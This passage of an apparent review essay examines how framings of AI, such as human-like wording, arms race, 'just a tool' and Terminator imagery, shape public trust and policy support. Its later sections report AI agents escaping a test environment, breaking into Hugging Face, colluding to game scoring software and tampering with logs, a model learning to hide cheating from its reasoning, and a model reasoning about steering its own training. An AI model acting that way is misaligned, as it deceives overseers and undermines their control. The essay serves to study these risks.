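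People did prefer the human-like description for recommendation systems and personal assistants, choosing it 56% of the time for each. Chance would not easily explain this result, even given that eight pairs were tested. The researchers used a different kind of human-like language for these products in each of two rounds, and the preference went the same way both times, which suggests that the type of product mattered more than the particular words. For drones, the share was 46%, which was not significantly different from an even split.

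The researchers also found that people aged 61 to 65 strongly preferred human-like descriptions. But they tested many groups, and neighboring age groups didn't show this preference, so this result may be due to chance.

Participants' explanations help explain the small effect. Many distrusted both products and picked the one that could do less harm, for example by trusting AI to transport goods but not passengers. Others preferred whichever product seemed to have a person in control, even when the description didn't mention one. A few didn't realize that the plain descriptions, though technically more accurate, were about AI.

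Inie and colleagues' experiment showed that human-like wording gave a product little advantage over its rival, though a forced choice between two products cannot show how much people trusted either. Because the wording was assigned at random, this is better evidence about cause than Cheng and colleagues' finding that the metaphors people chose themselves predicted their trust in AI. But the experiment used a single short description of an imaginary product. It did not test much stronger human-like language, such as a chatbot saying "I understand how you feel" every day for a year.

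There is still little evidence on metaphors for the chatbots people use now. In the 2026 experiment on sycophantic AI, a basic "AI" notice made no difference to trust, but the notice was a label rather than a metaphor.

### Who gets the credit?

Human-like language may have a greater effect on who people hold responsible. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait made with AI for more than $400,000, and some of the publicity suggested that the software was the artist. Ziv Epstein and colleagues studied this kind of language in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), which also predates ChatGPT.

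In one study, people who saw AI as more human-like assigned more responsibility to the software. The researchers then ran an experiment that described the AI system either as a tool an artist used or as an agent that created the work. The agent description shifted responsibility away from the artist and toward the people who developed the technology.

Here, calling software an agent mainly changed which humans people held responsible. That result is surprising, because the label might seem to free every human from responsibility. It makes sense if people think that an artist who uses a tool is still the author, while the behavior of an independent agent depends on whoever built it.

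The same shift could matter for regulation. If an AI system orders the wrong medicine, people who think of it as a tool may blame the nurse who used it, while those who think of it as an agent may blame the company that made it. But this extrapolates from art, where the main question is who deserves credit. People may reason differently about an injury, especially if they can read what the nurse and the company each did wrong.

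### What "race", "weapon", "tool" and "species" imply

Lawyers and politicians use metaphors to argue about who should control AI. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected dozens of them in *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review of AI metaphors in law and policy. Maas argues that these metaphors can influence how courts interpret existing laws and how the public debates new ones. The review explains how metaphors might affect policy but does not measure how much they do.

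Four common metaphors suggest different people to take charge and different things for them to do:

| Metaphor | Who should act | What they might do |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Rival governments and their leading companies | Move faster, or negotiate limits with each other |
| Nuclear weapon | A small number of governments | Restrict materials, inspect facilities and sign treaties |
| Tool | Users, employers and product regulators | Train users, set safety standards and punish misuse |
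| New species | Humanity as a whole, or whoever decides to create it | Avoid creating it, contain it or learn to live with it |

Each comparison leaves something out. Nuclear weapons need rare materials that inspectors can track, but anyone who obtains a copy of an AI model can run it on suitable computers. Private companies build most advanced AI, while governments control nuclear weapons. The tool metaphor works well for a spell checker but explains little about software that carries out long tasks unsupervised. Calling AI a "new species" suggests that it has its own interests but doesn't make clear which institution should respond.

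A metaphor's meaning also depends on who hears it. Some people will take "nuclear weapon" to mean a technology too dangerous to spread, and others one their country must have first. Researchers therefore can't work out a metaphor's effect on policy support from the comparison alone.

*The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a systematic review of 109 studies, found that scholars who analyze political texts typically study more negative and extreme metaphors than scholars who run experiments. Claims about the power of a dramatic metaphor may therefore be about language that nobody has tested. Nobody seems to have tested whether describing AI as a "nuclear weapon" or a "new species" changes support for particular policies. Epstein and colleagues did test "tool" against "agent", but they measured how people assigned responsibility for art.

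### Does talk of a race make people want to go faster?

The race metaphor matters most for policy toward China, since a country that slows down in a race risks losing. A race like the one to the moon has a finish line and a winner, but in an arms race both sides can keep spending more without becoming safer, which is why the phrase "arms race" also appears in arguments for arms control. Hearing that phrase could lead one person to want faster development and another to want a treaty.

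No experiment seems to have tested the race metaphor by describing the same competition between the United States and China with and without it. The closest evidence is Gallup's 2025 finding that strong support for building AI weapons roughly doubled if another country was building them. A rival building such weapons is itself a reason to change one's mind, and it can explain the increase without any effect from the word "race".

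Testing the race metaphor would take more than deleting the word "race". Brugman and colleagues distinguish metaphors in words from metaphors in concepts. A news story about which party is ahead in the polls treats an election as a contest even if it never uses the word "race". Similarly, an article on whether China is "catching up" with American AI companies would still contain the race metaphor after an editor removed the word.

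A fair experiment would give everyone the same facts about the two countries' AI industries, but describe the industries to one group as competitors in a race, to another as participants in an arms race, and to a third in literal terms. It would ask separately about speed, domestic regulation and cooperation with China, since a person could want all three. Researchers would need to decide in advance which answers counted as support for a race. If the crime experiments are any guide, the effects would be small.

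### Echoes and amplifiers

Some organizations already use experiments to choose metaphors for AI. The FrameWorks Institute, a US nonprofit that advises campaigners on how to present social issues, wants the public to understand that AI can reproduce discrimination and that people can control how it is used. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that it isn't conscious. It also recommends saying that AI "echoes" and "amplifies" society's biases.

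The advice is newer than most of the evidence. According to the methods supplement, FrameWorks Institute surveyed 7,867 US adults in three rounds between July 2022 and March 2023, though the supplement elsewhere gives December 2022 as the start of testing. The third round included a message that mentioned ChatGPT, so it must have followed the chatbot's release. If the July date is correct, the first round probably took place before the release, when few people had used a general-purpose chatbot. The institute held focus groups in August 2023 and its last interviews in August 2024.

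In the surveys, some people read a short message about AI and others read nothing. Everyone then rated their agreement with statements about AI, and the researchers combined the answers into scores from 0 to 100. These are the published results for the two metaphors:

| Message | Belief | Change compared with no message |
|---|---|---|
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8% (not significant) |
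| AI echoes the interests of powerful people | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |
| AI amplifies bias | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
| AI amplifies bias | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6% (marginal, p < .10) |

These changes are small, and the metaphors may not have caused them. The "echo" messages also explained that people are involved in every stage of AI development and that society is biased or unequal. Readers could have learned this from the messages without the metaphor, while the comparison group read nothing. A better comparison would use the same messages with "echoed" replaced by "repeated". The message about bias that used "echo" had no significant effect, so the passage about power probably had more influence than the metaphor.

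The three rounds tested 32 messages in total, with at least five groups of questions, which allows about 160 comparisons with the people who read nothing. If none of the messages had any effect, around eight of these comparisons would still be significant by chance at the usual 5% level. The supplement presents only results that support the recommendations, so it is hard to tell how many of those results would hold up in a new survey.

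The surveys also asked about policies, including audits of AI companies' data and a right to sue companies whose products cause harm. The institute does not report that any message changed support for these policies. In one-on-one interviews, some people who had read the "amplify" metaphor suggested more government regulation, but others suggested training for programmers or lessons in media literacy. The interviews had no control group, and being asked about bias in AI might have led people to suggest regulation even without the metaphor.

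*Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), FrameWorks Institute's August toolkit for campaigners, still recommends both metaphors. They may explain well how bias spreads, and campaigners have to choose some wording, but the published results don't show that either metaphor increases support for regulation.

The statement that AI isn't conscious seemed to have a more noticeable effect in the interviews and focus groups. Participants who had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over society appeared reassured, and began to discuss how people could control it. The institute considers this a success because it wants people to focus on present harms instead of what it calls "unrealized dystopian concerns". The focus groups had only 36 participants, and neither they nor the interviews had a comparison group. Software doesn't need to be conscious to pursue a goal its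 developers never intended, so the statement may have calmed people without giving them any information about how likely that is.

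## Do warnings of catastrophe change support for AI policy?

Some critics of the AI industry go further than the FrameWorks Institute and argue that talk of extinction makes present harms harder to fix. But campaigners who fear extinction hope that talking about it will win support for stricter laws. Both claims concern emphasis framing, and researchers have tested parts of each since ChatGPT's release.

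### Does talk of extinction distract people?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it. Later that year, the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* quotes their claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

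Critics who share this view say that speculation about future AI draws attention away from biased software, misinformation and lost jobs, and that this suits technology companies. They could be right if reading about extinction makes individuals care less about bias, or if the subject takes up institutions' money and regulators' time.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi surveyed 10,800 people recruited through Prolific to test the claim about individuals. They surveyed 3,000 Americans on February 1, 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on May 21, and 4,800 Americans on June 13. Nobody took part twice.

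One group of participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how significant their impact would be.

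The table compares people who read the headlines about existential risk with people who read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so the table gives the p-values they adjusted for multiple tests.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 (not significant) |
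| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 (p = .051) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Only the May result for impact fits the critics' claim. It was not quite statistically significant, and the larger June study did not reproduce it. The published p-value for June implies a margin of error of about 0.29 points, so the headlines are unlikely to have lowered the impact rating by more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. In February, reading about extinction even made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause immediate harm.

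This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people dismiss AI's present harms. But the survey asked everyone about both kinds of risk, which may have hidden the distraction that critics worry about. A person who reads about extinction every week may never think about biased hiring software until a researcher brings it up. The published effects also combine all the immediate harms, so they can't show whether people became less concerned about bias and more concerned about jobs.

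In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes fairly concludes that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the result as proof that the whole claim is false. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Answering that would require records of grants and legislation instead of a survey.

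Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about AI policies and a petition for responsible AI development, but their article doesn't report the results, so evidence on policy support has to come from other experiments.

### Longer texts and support for regulation

Research on how the news frames AI began before ChatGPT, when few people had knowingly used AI. Obozintsev analyzed and tested such framings in a 2018 thesis at the University of Delaware. Bingaman and colleagues drew on that work for the hopeful and alarming sentences in their 2020 study. Those sentences had small effects, perhaps because they were short.

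In May 2024, another group of researchers, funded by their university, tested full-length articles in a survey of 3,165 US adults. Some participants read a mock news story of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. Others read one of similar length on the same topics that warned of errors, surveillance and students who never learn to write. A control group read only a short definition of AI.

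The negative article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, and the positive one raised it by 0.24. People who had read the negative article rated federal regulation of AI just 0.21 points more important than the control group did. The positive article didn't significantly reduce support for regulation.

The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. This rule couldn't apply to the control group, which had no article to read. The groups that read articles ended up with 829 and 877 people, compared with 1,330 in the control group. If impatient people also have different views on AI, removing them only from the article groups could have affected the results. The published text also gives identical figures for support for AI and for whether its benefits outweigh its risks, so one set may be a copying error.

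*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found a similar pattern on a narrower subject, AI's environmental effects. The 2025 experiment involved 2,142 Americans and was funded by Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council. One text said that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more alongside other measures. Another said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. The texts cited either a scientist or a news report, which made little difference.

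Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. The negative text lowered their belief that AI would be good for the environment by 29 points, and the positive text raised it by 21. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies rose by 5.4 points after the negative text and fell by 4.2 after the positive one. The rise was significant on a one-tailed test (p = .027) but not quite on a two-tailed test (p = .053). The fall was not significant even on a one-tailed test (p = .069), although the paper's abstract presents it as a finding.

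Comparing the two experiments requires standard deviations. Brodeur and colleagues' published standard error for regulation, before adjusting for participants' characteristics, is 3.02 points. With 859 people in the negative groups and 426 in the control group, this implies a standard deviation of about:

3.02 / √(1/859 + 1/426) ≈ 51

The rise of 5.4 points is therefore an effect size (d) of about 0.11. Similar calculations give the other approximate figures:

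| Negative text | Effect on opinion of AI | Effect on support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Article on AI's risks, 2024 | −0.38 (support for developing AI) | +0.12 |
| Text on AI's energy use, 2025 | −0.49 (belief that AI helps the environment) | +0.11 |

In both cases, people's opinion of AI changed at least three times as much as their support for regulation. Someone who has just learned that AI uses a lot of electricity may still doubt that the government would regulate AI well.

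Support for a policy can change more when a message explains what the policy would achieve. Support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling rose by 15 points after people read that AI could save energy in buildings. The negative text described a problem but didn't explain how regulation would solve it. A warning about extinction has the same weakness if it doesn't mention a law that would make extinction less likely.

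### What campaigners have tested

Campaigners have run their own tests, often to choose between messages rather than to measure how much any message changes opinion. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk. Participants saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn from a list of 18, and chose the most and least compelling in each set.

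Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last of the six themes, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. People aged 18 to 24 were slightly more receptive to messages about existential risk, ranking them fourth.

This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether any of the 18 made people more willing to act. Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

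Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that warnings of extinction fail partly because people avoid thinking about death and partly because they can't relate an AI takeover to anything they have experienced. The second explanation fits their results better. The first is doubtful because messages about children did well even though people in focus groups connected the subject with teenagers' suicides, and messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than those about existential risk.

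A real incident may make such a takeover easier to imagine. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes US focus groups in which people used dials to rate a message as they listened. Engagious, a research firm, doesn't name a sponsor. In the first round, on July 28 and 29, 2026, the message cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

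Before the second round on August 13 and 20, details emerged of how OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings in the message with this story. Most participants hadn't heard about the incident, many were horrified, and they no longer found catastrophic risk far-fetched.

The second message also differed in other ways, such as calling AI "dehumanizing" instead of saying that it makes people dumber. Engagious provides no figures, and the two rounds were not a randomized comparison. Still, the change is plausible, because an actual break-in is evidence of what AI systems can do, while an executive's warning depends on trust in that executive. Participants also began mentioning films such as *2001* and *Terminator*, but the new message had referred to science fiction and Hollywood.

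However, even in the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that China would ignore any limits the United States set for itself, but most of them favored a binding international agreement.

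Researchers find much larger effects when they ask people whether they have changed their minds. In a pilot test by the campaigner Noah Wilson, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These answers are weak evidence, because people who have just read a persuasive text can guess what its author hopes to hear. Comparing their support for regulation with a control group's would avoid this problem.

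Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) pools experiments on more than 1,000 videos, conducted between January 2025 and March 2026. The firm, which advises Democrats, found that populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. The example it gives promises guaranteed jobs and health care, paid for by corporations and billionaires. Such a video might win votes without increasing worry about AI or support for AI safety laws.

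None of these tests compares the phrases "AI safety" and "AI security", and no published experiment seems to, so campaigners who prefer one are relying on their own judgment.

### When most people already agree

A message can't raise support for a law much if nearly everyone already supports it, which researchers call a ceiling effect. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has campaigned to keep states free to regulate AI. About 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children.

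Suppose opinions follow a bell curve and a message moves everyone by 0.2 standard deviations. If 50% support a law beforehand, support rises by eight percentage points. If 80% already support it, the same message adds about five points, and at 95% it adds less than two.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the views of 89 survey respondents changed after a talk at Harvard University. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, because almost all of them already agreed. The audience had chosen to attend, and there was no control group. Agreement with the same statement was lower in other groups, at 70% in a July 2023 poll of 1,001 US voters and about 40% among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

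Ceiling effects don't explain all the small changes in support for regulation. Average support in Brodeur and colleagues' control group was 42 out of 100, which left room for many people to become more supportive.

People can also reject a warning about extinction without opposing regulation. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined why some Americans disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, which 59% of an earlier sample had supported. The most common reason was that other problems mattered more. In about 23% of the explanations, people rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them thought AI posed other risks.

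Toscano and Stone's questions on liability show how such people might still support strong rules. 70% of voters supported major fines for a company whose AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% supported them for a company whose AI went rogue and shut down a power plant. Only 43% did so for a company whose AI gave incorrect help with studying. In the Seismic Foundation's test, children were a much more compelling theme than existential risk, but here almost as many people wanted to penalize a loss of control as harm to a child. They only had to decide what should happen if an AI system went rogue, not how likely that was.

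Support for a law also matters less politically if few people care much about it. Blue Rose Research found that AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other over the past year. Toscano and Stone randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI to test whether the issue could affect votes. Both Trump and Harris voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who wanted to make AI companies liable for harming children. The researchers caution that people who learn one fact about a candidate will probably give it more weight than they would in a real election.

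### One article and a year of news

Repeated polls show how much opinion changes outside experiments. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose by eight percentage points. It rose most among adults under 30, from 36% to 47%. The share of all adults who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 73% to 79%, and trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%.

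Concern about AI's environmental impact grew even faster. *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), a survey by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), found that 41% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about it. EPIC later reported that this share had reached 53%, and had risen from 38% to 60% among young people. Most people also wanted to limit the building of new data centers (62%) and make data centers pay for power grid upgrades (73%).

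If opinions follow a bell curve, Gallup's increase from 31% to 39% is a shift of about 0.22 standard deviations, and the increase from 41% to 53% is about 0.30. The negative texts, which took a few minutes to read, shifted opinions of AI by 0.38 and 0.49 standard deviations, so they seem to have changed answers more than a year of news did.

The effects of such texts can't simply add up over time, because someone who read ten negative articles in a year would then move by several standard deviations, and the public has moved far less. Much of the effect probably fades, or opposing messages cancel it out. Neither of the two experiments with longer texts questioned people again later or had a group that read both sides. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, people who read both the hopeful and the alarming sentences ended up between the groups that read only one kind.

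Opposing messages may not always be equally persuasive. Engagious also tested an optimistic script, but participants doubted its promises of miraculous gains in health, food production and the economy. In the 2024 experiment, the negative article had a larger effect than the positive one. But AI companies can also show people useful products, and a short survey text can't reproduce the experience of using one every day.

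Polls can't isolate the effect of warnings about extinction either. In Pew's surveys, concern about AI jumped between December 2022 and August 2023, a period that included both the extinction statement and the rapid spread of ChatGPT. Gallup's measure became less negative between 2023 and 2025, despite warnings of catastrophe from prominent scientists and executives. Gallup's 2026 survey took place in May, before the Hugging Face incident, so the incident can't have caused that year's rise.

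More recently, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans held that view. Blue Rose Research had found 57% in January 2026, but the difference doesn't establish an increase, because the polls came from different organizations and 15% of Blue Rose's respondents were unsure. Among Blue Rose's respondents who gave an opinion, 67% thought AI was moving too fast.

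Some campaigners now aim for repeated exposure instead of a single statement. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI, a group that warns about extinction, pays popular video creators to cover the subject. One paid collaboration on YouTube drew 1.6 million views, whereas all the videos on the group's own channel together drew just over 8,000 in 2025 and 2026. View counts don't measure whether the videos changed anyone's mind. ControlAI could test this by surveying the creators' regular viewers before a series of videos and again several months later, and comparing them with viewers of similar channels that had not covered AI.

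## Which framings distort judgments about alignment risk?

A message can make people more worried about AI and still leave them with a worse idea of what could go wrong. Someone may worry more because they learned that AI systems sometimes cheat on tests and hide it, or because they decided that a computer will one day wake up and hate people. A survey that measures only concern would record the same increase in either case.

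A framing distorts judgment when it moves beliefs away from the best available evidence. This was easy to identify with "Autopilot" because beliefs about the system could be checked against Tesla's manual. Future AI systems have no such manual, so judging framings of alignment risk takes more than one test.

### Three tests of distortion

People should judge the same thing the same way whichever of two equivalent names it is given. Suppose 500 people read a definition of some software under the name "AI", another 500 read the same definition under the name "Super Intelligence", and 40% of the first group but 52% of the second call the software dangerous. That 12-point gap is about twice the margin of error, so some people must be reacting to the name. Researchers can run this test without knowing how dangerous the software really is, but it can't show which group is closer to the truth. It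 also works only for names that mean the same thing, so it can't be used to compare "tool" with "arms race".

Beliefs should also not move away from the evidence. If a framing changes someone's estimate of a risk from b to b′, and the evidence supports the figure e, the distortion is:

D = |b′ − e| − |b − e|

A positive D means the person's estimate ended up further from what the evidence supports. Suppose an article raises a reader's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 8%. D is positive if the evidence supports a figure below the midpoint, 5%, and negative if above. An expert who puts the risk at 1% would conclude that the article misled the reader, while one who puts it at 20% would say it helped.

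AI experts disagree widely about alignment risk and lack good ways to settle the matter. Cotra (2026) calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, and says it has no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether models have just been trained to do well on those tests. Comparing people's beliefs with the evidence therefore works better for factual questions, such as whether AI systems have ever hidden their cheating, than for the probability of extinction.

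Finally, people should still tell likely failures from unlikely ones. This requires only a rough ranking of dangers. Suppose researchers show some people a picture of a film robot and ask everyone what they expect from advanced AI. In this invented example, the picture changes two beliefs:

| Belief | Without the picture | With the picture |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system will pursue goals its developers did not intend | 30% | 45% |
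| A conscious AI system will hate people | 10% | 40% |

The picture would raise concern, so a campaigner might call it a success. The increase in the belief that AI will pursue unintended goals may be an improvement, since AI systems already do this in small ways. But belief in a hateful machine rose twice as much. People who didn't see the picture were three times as likely to expect unintended goals as hatred, while those who saw it were almost equally likely to expect either.

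What people think would make AI dangerous affects which precautions they want. Someone who fears a hateful machine may feel safe with software that is polite and not conscious, but someone who fears unintended goals will want to know how the company trained and tested it. Some people probably connect the danger with consciousness, since the FrameWorks Institute's participants seemed reassured to read that AI isn't conscious.

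A reassuring slogan can distort judgment in the same way. If "it's just autocomplete" lowered people's estimates for both failures to 5%, they would be calmer but could no longer tell which failure was more likely.

### What researchers know about misalignment

AI systems already do things their developers didn't intend, often to get a better score. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the safety organization Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their findings. OpenAI had put about 1,200 agents in separate test environments, but they communicated without permission. Within four hours they had a general way to cheat, and they then worked together for days to make the scoring software accept it. They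 also tried to tamper with logs. The agents didn't need to hate anyone to do this, and at least one refused to take part.

Training can also teach a model to stop mentioning its cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Words related to cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the problem was shrinking, but signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheats that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

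Google didn't use this small run for any product. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning cheating at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa also report that Gemini 4 Argon itself did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although it occasionally tried to game its grading during training.

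The safety lab Apollo Research found a different warning sign in GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions might influence its later training. It seemed to be protecting goals that, according to its reasoning, its developers wanted. But the same reasoning could lead a model with bad goals to behave well until training ended and then pursue those goals. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit came from learning to seek rewards in training.

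These findings don't mean that current systems are likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behavior. The company admits that its models may be better at hiding their abilities, or at recognizing tests, than it believes.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026. But they gave the models' limited capabilities as the main reason, ahead of safeguards and alignment training, and considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They worked only from Anthropic's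 internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. METR exists to look for such dangers, so its agreement is some evidence that the present risk is low.

The evidence supports ranking some judgments about alignment risk as more accurate than others, but it doesn't support an exact probability. AI systems cheat, and they sometimes conceal the cheating or cooperate in it, so it is a mistake to think software can't pursue an unintended goal. Expecting the chatbots of 2026 to wipe out humanity is also at odds with the best available assessment. How dangerous much more capable systems will be is an open question.

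### Six framings compared

No experiment seems to have measured whether any common framing of AI changes what people believe about misalignment in particular. Most verdicts in this table therefore come from comparing what a framing implies with the evidence, and they don't show that people draw the implied conclusion. "Autopilot" is there for comparison.

| Framing | Mistaken conclusion it could encourage | Has anyone measured that belief? | Verdict | Basis |
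|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot uprising | AI is dangerous only if it becomes conscious and hostile | No | Misleading about the cause | Reasoning |
| "Just a tool" or "autocomplete" | Software cannot pursue an unintended goal | No | Misleading about agents | Reasoning |
| AI as a person | A friendly manner shows good goals | Partly: people rate "AI" as human-like | Useful for goals, misleading about feelings | Mostly reasoning |
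| "Super Intelligence" for all AI | Existing products surpass people | No | Likely to confuse | Reasoning |
| Arms race | The rival is the only danger, and nobody can slow down | No | Partly accurate, but incomplete | Reasoning |
| "Normal technology" | AI needs no special precautions | No | A view to argue about, not a distortion in itself | Reasoning |
| "Autopilot" | Drivers can safely let go of the wheel | Yes | Distortion | Measured beliefs |

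### The argument over the Terminator

In stories about robot uprisings, AI becomes conscious, turns against humanity and attacks openly. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, warned against treating such stories as evidence. Screenwriters choose events because they make a good film, so a plot doesn't show how likely those events are. Yudkowsky also pointed out that people can know a story is invented and still use it as a starting point when they think about the future. Arguing over whether AI will be like *The Terminator* gives one scenario a great deal of attention without evidence to justify it.

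Ed Finn raised a similar objection in *The New York Times*. According to Good Authority, he considered stories about rogue machines a dangerous way to think about AI because they influence decisions about how real systems should operate. As a partial answer, Carpenter and Young offered their research on autonomous weapons, in which they found no effect of such stories on the public as a whole.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell objects to how these films portray the psychology of AI. He argues that an AI system can be dangerous without malice or consciousness if it can pursue a goal that people specified badly. In one of his examples, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

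In a June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) rates incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted and by what it did to avoid detection. This fits the argument above because neither scale measures anger or awareness.

Some people who worry about AI think the objections to *The Terminator* have gone too far. *AI Risk is Like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the film and the warnings of many researchers share a core scenario in which people build an AI system they can't control and it turns against them. By this argument, campaigners who say the danger is nothing like the film are also misleading the public.

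The plot of *Terminator 2* supports the post's point. Skynet attacks after its operators panic and try to switch it off, so it has much the same reason to resist as Russell's coffee robot.

But in the film, the danger also begins when Skynet becomes self-aware, and the war that follows is obvious. A viewer might conclude that there is nothing to fear from a machine until it becomes self-aware. There was no such signal in Google's training run, because the model's reasoning looked better as its behavior got worse.

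Whether the comparison helps or harms depends on what people take from it, which the existing experiments don't show. The 2020 studies of film pictures and of AI in entertainment predate ChatGPT, and neither measured why people thought AI might turn against humanity.

An experiment with the two beliefs in the invented example could answer the question quite cheaply. Researchers could score each person +1 for expecting only unintended goals, −1 for expecting only hatred, and 0 for expecting both or neither. The average score would be 0.20 without the picture and 0.05 with it. If the two answers were unrelated, the variance of the scores would be about 0.30 without the picture and 0.49 with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, each group would need about this many people:

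n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 + 0.49) / 0.15² ≈ 275

Detecting a difference a third as large would take about nine times as many people, roughly 2,500 per group. If the picture raised both beliefs equally, the 2022 post would look right and Russell's worry would look exaggerated. If it mainly raised the belief about hatred, campaigners would have a good reason to avoid it, even though it raised concern.

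### "Just a tool" and "autocomplete"

Calling AI "just a tool" suggests that it does only what its user wants, and that any harm must therefore come from a mistake or a bad user. Calling a chatbot "autocomplete" suggests that it only continues text and can't be trying to achieve anything.

Describing AI as a tool or a text predictor is partly accurate, but both descriptions leave out the later stages of training. Many people use AI as a tool, for jobs like drafting emails, and language models learn from huge amounts of text by predicting what comes next. Companies then train the models further by rewarding good answers and completed tasks, and a model can learn to get the reward in ways its developers never wanted.

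The agents that attacked Hugging Face produced their messages one piece of text at a time, so "autocomplete" describes part of how they worked. But that label would have been little help in predicting that they would spend days trying to fool the scoring software. Similarly, "it just moves pieces" is true of a chess program, but an opponent also needs to know that it chooses moves in order to win.

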